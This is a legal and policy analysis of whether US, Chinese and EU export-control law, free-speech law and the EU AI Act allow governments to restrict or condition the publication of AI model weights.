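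## Can a government forbid the publication of model weights?

A government that controls software exports can usually claim some power over the publication of weights, because people abroad can download whatever is on a public website. The United States, China and the European Union all have such controls, but they exempt software that is already public, and none of them now stops an ordinary developer from uploading a new model. The hard legal question concerns the upload, which turns a private file into a public one.

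A ban on publication might also violate freedom of speech, but a court needs to decide that only if a statute authorises the ban.

### What counts as published

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) stop applying to unclassified technology and software once it is published. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines published material as that which "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A publisher can meet this test by putting the material in an open library, selling it to any subscriber who wants it, handing it out at an open conference or posting it on a public website. Even the section on military-intelligence users, which Commerce invoked against Anthropic in June 2026, covers only items subject to the EAR.

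Some releases of weights would fail the test. When Meta introduced its first LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers it had approved, which is not publication in this sense. Meta's later Llama licences let users pass the weights on, but with conditions, including that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get a separate licence. The exclusion probably still applies, because these conditions look more like restrictions on who may use the model than on dissemination. Commerce could still treat them as restrictions on dissemination, so a developer who wants to be safe would choose a permissive licence such as MIT's, which lets anyone copy and share the weights.

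### Does the upload itself need a licence?

Suppose a company in Seattle trains a model and then posts the weights on a public download site. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the weights before the upload, because they are American and unpublished, but not afterward, because they are public. No provision explicitly covers whether the EAR apply to the upload itself.

Commerce could point to the past tense in the regulation, which frees software from control once somebody "has" made it available. Nobody has made the weights available until the upload finishes, so if the download site's servers are in Ireland, the company is sending unpublished weights out of the country, however briefly they stay unpublished. The exclusion does free certain transfers before publication, such as sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's foreign reviewers. But a download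 site is not a reviewer, and Commerce could argue that by listing those transfers it left all others under control.

The company has the better argument, because the regulation names posting on a public website as a way to publish. If posting needed a licence, the exclusion would protect everyone except the publisher. Commerce's older guidance also favours the company. In a set of questions and answers included in the regulations until 2016, Commerce said that a scientist needed no licence to send a paper on controlled research to a publisher abroad, because the rules did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". An upload to a public site fits that description, although the guidance dealt with a paper that people read, not a file that a computer runs.

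The location of the servers also matters. If they are in Oregon, the upload stays in the United States. The file first leaves the country when someone abroad downloads it, but by then anyone can get it, so it is already published.

### Encryption and gun files

Commerce has closed this gap for two kinds of software. One is encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Under section 734.17 of the EAR, putting controlled encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach is an export unless the publisher takes adequate precautions against foreign downloads. This software also stays controlled after publication unless it meets extra conditions, because the published-information exclusion has an exception for encryption.

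Those conditions are now light. A programmer may publish encryption source code without a licence, and since 2021 has had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. To do so, the programmer emails the code or its web address to BIS and to a coordinator for the National Security Agency. Once the source code qualifies, the program compiled from it may also be published without a licence.

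The exception for gun files, which Commerce added in January 2020, is stricter. The EAR still apply after someone posts a file online if the file is ready to feed into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm, its frame or its receiver. This exception resembles the rule a government would need to control open weights, because it covers a file that anyone can copy and that a machine can use directly.

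Neither exception mentions model weights, but both show that the published-information exclusion is only a regulation, which Commerce can amend. The department could add one paragraph to keep weights above some threshold subject to the EAR after publication, and another to define posting them as an export. It could probably do so quickly, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from most of the usual rulemaking procedure. A milder option, modeled on the notice for encryption code, would require developers to tell the government about a release but not to wait for approval.

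### The one American control on weights

Commerce has written only one entry for model weights on its export control list, and that entry excluded published weights. The entry, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described the targeted models as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

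According to the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the entry covered the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the developer had not published them. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and Commerce would presume against granting one if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 allied countries. But companies based in those countries could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with American chips.

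Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size, and closed models were exempt if they were less powerful than the most powerful open one. The second exemption meant that the threshold for closed models could rise. If somebody had published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could have freely exported the weights of a weaker closed model, even one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, because a foreign rival could already download something better. The publisher could be anyone in the world, including a Chinese company. In January 2025 the second exemption had no practical effect, since no known open-weight model had passed 10²⁶ operations.

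Commerce protected deliberate publication even in the rule's security guidelines for approved foreign data centres. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines. If someone could extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow programming interface. The guidelines ended by stating that nothing in them applied to "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so a company subject to these requirements could still choose to publish its weights.

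That choice is easier to understand if the aim was to keep secret weights from a rival. It makes little sense as a way to prevent dangerous uses of a model, because publication gives the weights to that rival and everyone else. Commerce could accept the risk in 2025 partly because open models were then weaker than the best closed ones.

### Repeal by press release

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In one version of the press release, the department said it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other it said it had "initiated" one. The department had not repealed the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

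A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, considered the planned repeal and the refusal to enforce separately in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision of 12 May 2026. The repeal was not yet final, because Commerce had taken none of the steps required for it. The refusal to enforce was final, because officials had told their staff to stop applying the rule to anyone. GAO therefore concluded that the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that makes agencies send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast way to reject them.

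Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO answered that the announcement had suspended licensing and reporting duties in practice and so changed companies' obligations. The decision did not force Commerce to start enforcing the controls, and courts have little role in disputes under the Congressional Review Act. The decision mainly confirmed that 4E091 was still law, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic a month later relied on other provisions.

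The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's regulations on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The new rule states that the government never enforced those regulations, so no one had occasion to test in court whether Commerce could control weights in this way.

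### What Commerce could still do

The repeal did not change the statute, which gives Commerce a general power to maintain the control list. The department could use that power to list weights again. Even without a listing, unpublished American weights remain subject to the EAR's restrictions on dangerous uses and users. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) makes this point about all goods and software of American origin.

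Commerce could also use the Export Control Reform Act's provision on emerging and foundational technologies, which Lutnick cited in June. The government would first have to consider whether a control would work. Cremean expects judges to defer to the department on export questions, but argues that most controls on AI software would do little good and that any new ones should be narrow.

Open weights give that argument some force. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The open models in that comparison were Chinese, so an export ban that stopped an American developer from publishing a model no better than these would keep almost nothing from anyone. The case for a ban is much stronger if the model can do something dangerous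 that no public model can. Even a four-month delay could then give software companies time to fix the flaws the model would find.

The emerging-technology provision requires a public comment period, so it would be of little use against a release planned for next week. The EAR contain a quicker tool, a holding category called 0Y521. With the agreement of the Defense and State departments, Commerce can put an item there if the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy requires control. The item then needs a licence for every destination except Canada, initially for one year, while officials decide on a lasting classification. In January 2020 Commerce used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images.

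An "is informed" letter would be faster still. Commerce could send one to the company in Seattle on Monday, while the weights are unpublished and the EAR plainly apply to them. The company could reply that posting them on an American server is publication, not export. It might well win, for the reasons already given, but its managers would be risking prison on an argument that no court has accepted for model weights. Most would probably postpone the upload. If the weights were already published by Wednesday, a letter sent then would have no effect unless Commerce had first amended the exclusion for published software.

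### China's draft catalogue

China's proposed rules apply directly to the upload of model weights, which they treat as an export. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law requires the commerce ministry to keep a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted, according to the ministry's answers in *Commerce Ministry Responds on Adding AI to the Export Catalogue* (2026), published by the financial site JRJ. On 16 October 2026, the ministry proposed 40 additions. In its draft (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), 23 of these concern AI, including large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing.

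Under China's export controls, companies need a licence to export restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited group includes certain agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data. AI techniques for generating and altering malicious code are also prohibited, but techniques for using AI to find software vulnerabilities are only restricted.

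For most developers, the important entry is the one on the core technology of large models. *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), an article in the magazine *South Reviews*, lists its thresholds. The draft restricts a model if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The ranking test would make a model's legal status depend partly on its competitors, since a model in tenth place drops out of the top ten when somebody releases a better one.

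Technology already in the public domain, through an open-source release or an academic paper, is exempt from control. Rong applies this exemption to current models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, but their open versions are exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and reaches the threshold through its ranking, but it is also exempt because DeepSeek has posted the full weights under the MIT licence. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds two trillion parameters, but it is not exempt because its weights are closed.

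A model that nobody has released yet cannot use the exemption either. In *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue*, Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministry counts open-sourcing an AI technology as an export, but one that qualifies for automatic licensing. The ministry described this as letting companies export more or less as soon as they file. Automatic licensing would be of little use for prohibited technologies, since a company cannot get a licence to export those.

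The ministry also distinguished moving a model abroad from running it in China for foreign users. A company that installs a restricted model on a customer's servers in another country is exporting it and needs a licence, though the licence may be automatic if the company uses its own cloud there. If foreigners only use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface, the company is not exporting it. The American order of June 2026 took the opposite position on hosted models.

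### Registration before export

Part of the scheme took effect while the catalogue was still a draft. From 16 October until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the ministry. This duty applies when an exporter transfers ownership of a technology abroad or licenses its use abroad, and when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a technology in China. The ministry can add further cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

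Rong credits the case of the AI company Manus with pushing the Chinese government towards formal rules on foreign owners. Manus developed its agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least two billion dollars. In April 2026 Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it would stay independent.

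How registration applies to an open-weight release is less clear. An open-source licence permits people abroad to use the technology, so a developer in Hangzhou would be wise to register before uploading a restricted model. But the developer must state the recipient, destination country and expected price on the form, and an open release has no particular recipient, goes to every country and is free.

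Automatic licensing is a weak control if the ministry grants every application. But it tells officials about a release before it happens, and they could later withdraw automatic approval for models they consider too dangerous. In July, Reuters reported that the authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). That month, Uren predicted that the flow of powerful open-weight models would soon end, partly because the Chinese government would not tolerate models whose safeguards anyone can remove. The October draft doesn't go as far as Uren predicted, but it creates the procedure that a stricter policy would need.

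### The European exclusion

The European Union controls exports of civilian items with military uses through Regulation 2021/821, usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. Its definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union. Posting a file publicly from Paris, even on a server in France, therefore counts as an export more clearly than posting one from Seattle does under the American rules.

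The regulation nevertheless has little effect on model weights. A developer normally needs authorisation only for items in Annex I, the Union's control list, which has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. The annex also excludes software and technology "in the public domain", which it defines as available without restrictions on further dissemination. Under that definition, copyright restrictions do not take a work out of the public domain, which helps a developer whose open-weight licence reserves some rights. The American text has no equivalent provision on copyright.

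The European definition also uses the past tense, so it raises the same difficulty about the moment of upload. This would matter in practice only if the Union added weights to its control list. It adopts most entries after governments have agreed on them in international export control groups, which can take years.

Individual member states can act faster. Article 9 lets a country prohibit the export of an unlisted item, or require authorisation for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands has used this kind of national control for chip-making machines. France could in principle do the same for the weights of a dangerous model before their release. The public-domain exclusion might not prevent this, because it limits what Annex I covers and Article 9 concerns items outside that annex. But a French measure would not bind a developer in Germany, who could still upload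 a similar model.

### The same upload from Seattle, Hangzhou and Paris

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, without using sensitive state data, and plans to publish the weights tomorrow under the MIT licence. The table compares the developer's position under export law in each place. The Chinese column assumes that the October draft becomes law unchanged.

| Question | Seattle | Hangzhou | Paris |
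|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model on a control list today? | No | Yes, as a restricted technology | No |
| Does the developer need permission to upload? | Probably not | Yes, but the licence is automatic | No |
| Do officials learn of the release in advance? | Only if the developer tells them | Yes, from the application | Only if the developer tells them |
| How could they stop it? | A letter to the developer or a new listing | Refusing the automatic licence or moving the model to the prohibited group | A national measure under Article 9 |
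| Does export law cover the weights the day after? | No | No | Not under the Union's list |

The American developer would have been in much the same position while 4E091 was law, because that entry exempted open weights. A closed model of the same size would have needed an export licence. The Chinese draft also makes publication easier than a private sale, because its automatic licence for open source does not cover a company that licenses an unpublished restricted model to one foreign customer.

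Advance notice may matter more than the formal power to refuse. American officials can delay the Seattle upload in several ways, but they have to learn of the plan and judge the danger before tomorrow. The federal testing scheme is voluntary, so a developer who expects officials to object can publish without telling them.

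## Does freedom of speech protect the release of model weights?

If Congress required a licence to publish the weights of a very large model, the developer in Seattle would probably sue under the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts also apply the amendment to federal agencies and the states. The developer would argue that computer code can be speech and that weights resemble code in the ways that matter. It would also argue that the licence requirement is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech.

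No court has ruled whether the First Amendment covers model weights, so both sides argue from cases about encryption programs, DVD software and files for printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) concluded that the older cases support a much narrower claim than the slogan "code is speech".

### Encryption programs and DVD software

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, which required a licence under export rules. When the State Department refused to license either the source code or the academic paper describing it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*), Bernstein sued and won.

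In 1999 two judges on a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the source code was expression. They reasoned that people write source code partly for other people to read, and the evidence showed that cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. They gave no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs, because they had no evidence that people used it to express anything. The third judge thought the source code was a tool for building an encryption machine.

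*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the dispute became moot. Other courts still cite the opinion's reasoning.

A year later the Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley*. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. But the court left the export rules in place and sent the case back to a lower court to weigh the government's reasons for controlling what the code could do.

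In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley for posting the source code and object code of a program that decrypted DVDs. A copyright statute forbids distributing such tools. The Second Circuit held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, but that programmers can communicate with one another through code, including object code. Corley still lost, because the statute restricted his program for its ability to decrypt films, which the court did not regard as speech.

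*Corley* therefore helps both sides in a dispute about weights. A developer can cite it to argue that experts can communicate through a file made for machines. The government can answer that the court still upheld an order against posting the file, because of what the file could do.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working single-shot pistol with no serial number. It first challenged the federal export rules, which the Fifth Circuit left in force in 2016 while the case continued, without deciding whether the files were speech. The company later settled with the government. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) follows the dispute from that settlement to New Jersey, which in 2018 made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

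In February 2026, the Third Circuit rejected the company's argument that all its files were speech. Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone who claims its protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses something. She said courts should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates, if anything. She rejected the comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. She instead compared code to an aeronautical chart, which conveys information but which courts have treated as a technical product, much like a compass.

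The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal without deciding whether gun files are speech. It did so because the company's complaint had not explained what the files were or what ideas they conveyed, and the company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those facts.

In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the federal appeals courts now disagree over whether the First Amendment covers any code that communicates or requires further evidence that the code is expressive (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, Supreme Court docket, 2026). The justices have not announced whether they will hear the case. A ruling for the company would make it easier for developers to claim protection for weights. If New Jersey wins, each developer could have to prove what its weights express.

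### Are weights enough like source code?

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are almost never anybody's expression. A training process produces them, not a person, and nobody can read them. Leading researchers needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin to understand the inner workings of one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive when someone intends to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. Salib and colleagues think weights meet neither condition.

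Rozenshtein makes the same point by comparing the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer sees the weights only as a list of numbers. Because a computer uses those numbers to run the model, Rozenshtein thinks the weights are closer to object code. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) therefore expect courts to protect the training algorithms that people write and discuss, but not the weights those algorithms produce.

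The main argument for protection is that scientists communicate partly by sharing weights. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the software organisation Mozilla and a group of academics warned the US government that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". CDT (2024) added in its own comments that the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. Researchers share weights so that colleagues can check a result, study how a model works or adapt it for a new experiment. This looks much like the communication between programmers that the Second Circuit recognised in *Corley*.

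Rozenshtein answers with an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to let someone take it apart, but that does not make a padlock speech. People can learn about any object by examining it, so the fact that researchers learn from weights is not enough to support the scientific argument. That argument is strongest when a university publishes weights as evidence for a paper's claims, and weakest when a company releases them to customers who will run the model without examining the weights. Under Krause's test, two identical files could be treated differently.

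Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, disputes the comparison with machine instructions. He argues that the instructions are in the algorithms, while the weights are data that represent a large body of human writing. Developers choose what writing to include and how much each part counts. A language model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for instance, would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis compares these choices to the editorial choices that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and arrange posts. He also thinks it doesn't matter that people cannot read weights, since they cannot read the marks on a music CD either.

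But a CD player recovers the song that the musicians recorded, whereas a model produces new text that its developer may not have imagined or would reject. Paradis accepts that weights are far more abstract than an ordinary recording, but he finds no precedent that makes this decisive. His argument is more persuasive against a law about what a model may learn or output than against one about what it can do. It also covers only language models, and he assumes that a model of protein folding gets the same protection as other scientific data.

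Even if weights are not speech, restricting them can affect the speech of the people who use them. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, including an AI system. Salib denies that a model's answers are anyone's protected speech, but agrees that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. Rozenshtein thinks this protection would rarely extend to weights because most people can use a hosted model. This reasoning is weaker for people who want to discuss subjects that hosted models refuse, or who cannot let a provider see their conversations.

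Under current case law, the government has the better argument about a company's ordinary release of weights. It could still lose in a court that followed *Junger*, and a law broad enough to cover university research would be harder to defend. A careful legislator would therefore plan for some First Amendment review.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

If the First Amendment applies, the outcome depends largely on how closely a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not restrict speech more than that interest requires, though it need not be the least restrictive method available. If a law does not affect protected speech, a court normally asks only whether it has a rational basis.

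Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that target what people say, and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws. For example, a ban on criticising the army targets content, while a limit on loudspeaker volume is content-neutral because it applies whatever the speaker is saying. The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* chose intermediate scrutiny because the government was concerned with what the code did. Salib and colleagues expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to safety laws about weights, if they apply any scrutiny at all. Paradis expects strict scrutiny for laws on the size, development or release of language models, but notes that the government has sometimes won under that standard in national security cases.

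A law that targets the abilities of an AI tool can also survive an early challenge. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to temporarily block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces sexualised images of real people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found the balance of equities strongly favoured the state. The ruling did not settle whether weights are speech.

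### When is a licence a prior restraint?

The government licenses drugs and aircraft without raising a free-speech problem. A licence becomes a prior restraint only when it is closely connected to expression, so to challenge licensing on this ground, the developer must first show that publishing weights involves speech.

Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" prior restraints from "administrative" ones. They consider government classification of AI research a classic restraint. To defend it, officials would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The Nixon administration could not meet a similarly demanding standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher consider requiring approval before a model's release an administrative restraint, and think courts would probably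 allow it.

A permit system that restricts speech needs safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt judicial review. The two judges in the *Bernstein* majority objected to the encryption rules partly because the rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked such safeguards. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, although it is unclear whether weights are speech.

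This advice would affect which statute the government should use. The Export Control Reform Act gives Commerce wide discretion and exempts its decisions from the general statute on judicial review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. If Commerce simply added weights to the export rules, a developer could challenge the rules for lacking safeguards. Congress could avoid much of that problem by passing a new law with clear criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal.

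### *TikTok v. Garland*

The most important recent case on national security and speech is the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had made it unlawful for companies in the United States to distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless its Chinese owner gave up control of the American operation. TikTok and some of its users argued that this violated the First Amendment.

The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. According to the Federalist Society, the justices considered the law content-neutral because Congress was worried about China's access to data on 170 million American users, not about what people posted. Congress had named one company, but TikTok's scale and exposure to foreign control justified treating it differently.

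The lower court had also accepted the argument that China might covertly manipulate what Americans saw. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland* notes that the lower court upheld the law under a more demanding standard than the Supreme Court did. The Supreme Court relied on the concern about data collection and said its decision should be read narrowly.

The decision helps a government that wants to restrict foreign AI services, because a model hosted in China can collect its users' prompts much as TikTok collected data. It helps less with open weights, because an American can run a downloaded Chinese model offline, without sending data to its developer. The government would need another reason to ban the weights.

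### A licence, a named ban and a foreign-origin ban

Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government few ways to regulate open-weight models. Judging by the free-speech cases alone, the safest appears to be requiring a licence for all models above a stated amount of training computation, which is content-neutral because it applies whatever views a model expresses. Salib and colleagues defended a related measure, California's SB 1047, before the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, or to take precautions that would usually rule out open release.

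A licence requirement based only on computation would be harder to defend than SB 1047, because it would cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. An imperfect threshold could still survive intermediate scrutiny, particularly if developers could get a licence quickly by showing that their model was safe. Salib and colleagues would expect the requirement to fail if officials rejected every application unread or set a standard that nobody could meet.

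A ban on one named model could fit the danger more closely. If tests showed that the model could attack power stations and no public model could, officials would have a specific reason to stop only that release. *Corley* also shows that a judge can forbid someone to post a particular program. But if a court treats weights as speech, an order against one planned release would closely resemble the order the government sought against publication of the Pentagon Papers.

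A developer that had publicly criticised officials could also argue that they banned its model as punishment for that criticism, and it could win even if the court decided that weights were not speech. Anthropic won its August ruling against the Pentagon's measures with a similar argument, in a dispute that did not involve weights. The judge found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports.

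This makes the named ban the most vulnerable of the three to legal challenge when the developer is American. It could fail on either of two grounds, and the government would need strong evidence about the particular model to defend it on either. Judges may still accept a security reason for singling out one company, as the appeals court in Washington showed when it sided with the Pentagon in September.

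A ban on all models from China might violate the First Amendment. A Chinese company acting abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want its model may have a right to receive it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If Congress banned Chinese models because they repeat Communist Party views, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. A ban aimed at hidden flaws that let an attacker control a model would be content-neutral, and *TikTok* suggests that judges would give considerable weight to the government's security judgement.

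The government would still have to explain why it needed to ban every Chinese model, including small ones with no known flaw. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council in July 2026, asks how such a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. He proposes narrower measures, such as keeping particular models out of government purchases. A ban under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, would also have to fall outside the statute's exception for informational materials, which helped TikTok win in court in 2020.

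### The same question in European law

European courts would probably spend less time deciding whether weights are speech. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information (Article 11), scientific research (Article 13) and the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16). Even if a court decided that weights were not speech, a company could still rely on its business freedom, and a university could rely on its freedom of research.

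Most of the argument would then be about proportionality. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a restriction must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary for a public aim or to protect other people's rights. A court asks whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive. Content neutrality matters less than in the United States. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld a temporary ban on the broadcaster RT France, even though the EU had imposed it because of Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine.

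If France used its national export power to stop a developer in Paris from publishing weights, the developer could ask why testing and a short delay would not be enough. As with an American export ban, France's answer would be much stronger if no public model had the same dangerous ability.

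## What can the European Union order a model's provider to do?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a general power to order AI models off the market since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect. American officials have no such power. The Act is a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and it treats AI models much as older EU laws treat toys and machinery. A developer does not need a licence to release a model, but once the model is on the EU market, its provider has legal duties. The Commission's AI Office can require the provider to supply information, fix the model or withdraw it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

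### Which developers the Act covers

Under Article 3, a provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Article 2 applies the Act to providers wherever they are established. Under Article 54, providers outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before they place a model on the market. The representative keeps documents and answers officials' questions, but the provider pays any fines for breaking the rules on models.

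The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials read these terms. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can produce language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which means roughly that it is among the most capable models and could cause serious harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, even if training has not finished.

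All providers must document their models for the authorities and for businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

### A free upload to a foreign site

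Suppose the developer in Hangzhou, which trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, uploads the weights to a download site with servers in Oregon. The developer has no office in Europe and does not charge for the weights.

The Commission's guidelines count the first upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" among the ways a developer places a model on that market, along with the first offer through a programming interface, a cloud service or an app. They treat the developer as the provider even if the download site has duties of its own.

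The developer could dispute whether it supplied the model "in the course of a commercial activity", as Article 3 requires. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, under which the answer depends on the circumstances of each case, including how regularly someone supplies products and with what intentions. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services is acting commercially, but a student who posts one experimental model probably isn't.

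The other question is whether the upload was a supply on the *Union* market. For ordinary goods sold online, the test under EU law is whether the seller directs the offer at people in the Union, and a website that Europeans can merely open is not enough. Courts look at signs such as the language of the offer and where the seller will deliver. If they applied the same test to models, a developer with instructions only in Chinese and no European customers could argue that it had not supplied the Union market. The argument would not be strong, because a download site delivers everywhere and the guidelines do not require any sign that the developer had Europeans in mind.

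A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by ruling out its model's use in the Union. The guidelines discuss a foreign developer that supplies a model to another foreign company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the Union. The developer is the model's provider unless it has ruled out distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the company selling the product becomes the provider.

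Meta tried something similar in 2024, when its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU. But the licence let Europeans use other companies' products containing those models, so it would probably fail the guidelines' test, which requires the exclusion to cover such products too. The guidelines do not specify whether a licence clause would be enough for an ordinary download page, where someone in the EU can ignore the clause and download the file.

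### What the open-source exemption removes

Articles 53 and 54 excuse providers of some open-source models from part of these duties. These providers need not write the technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model, and those outside the Union need not appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training data.

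The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Hangzhou model used thirty times the computation at which the Act presumes such a risk, so its developer has all the duties despite the MIT licence. The developer could try to persuade the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. But it could not rely on the model's safeguards, because the guidelines treat those as a way to reduce systemic risk, not as proof that none exists.

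For smaller models, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use or a limit on the number of users, such as the 700 million a month in Meta's Llama licences, disqualifies the model. A model is also disqualified if people can get it only from the developer's own website and that site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. The licence may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

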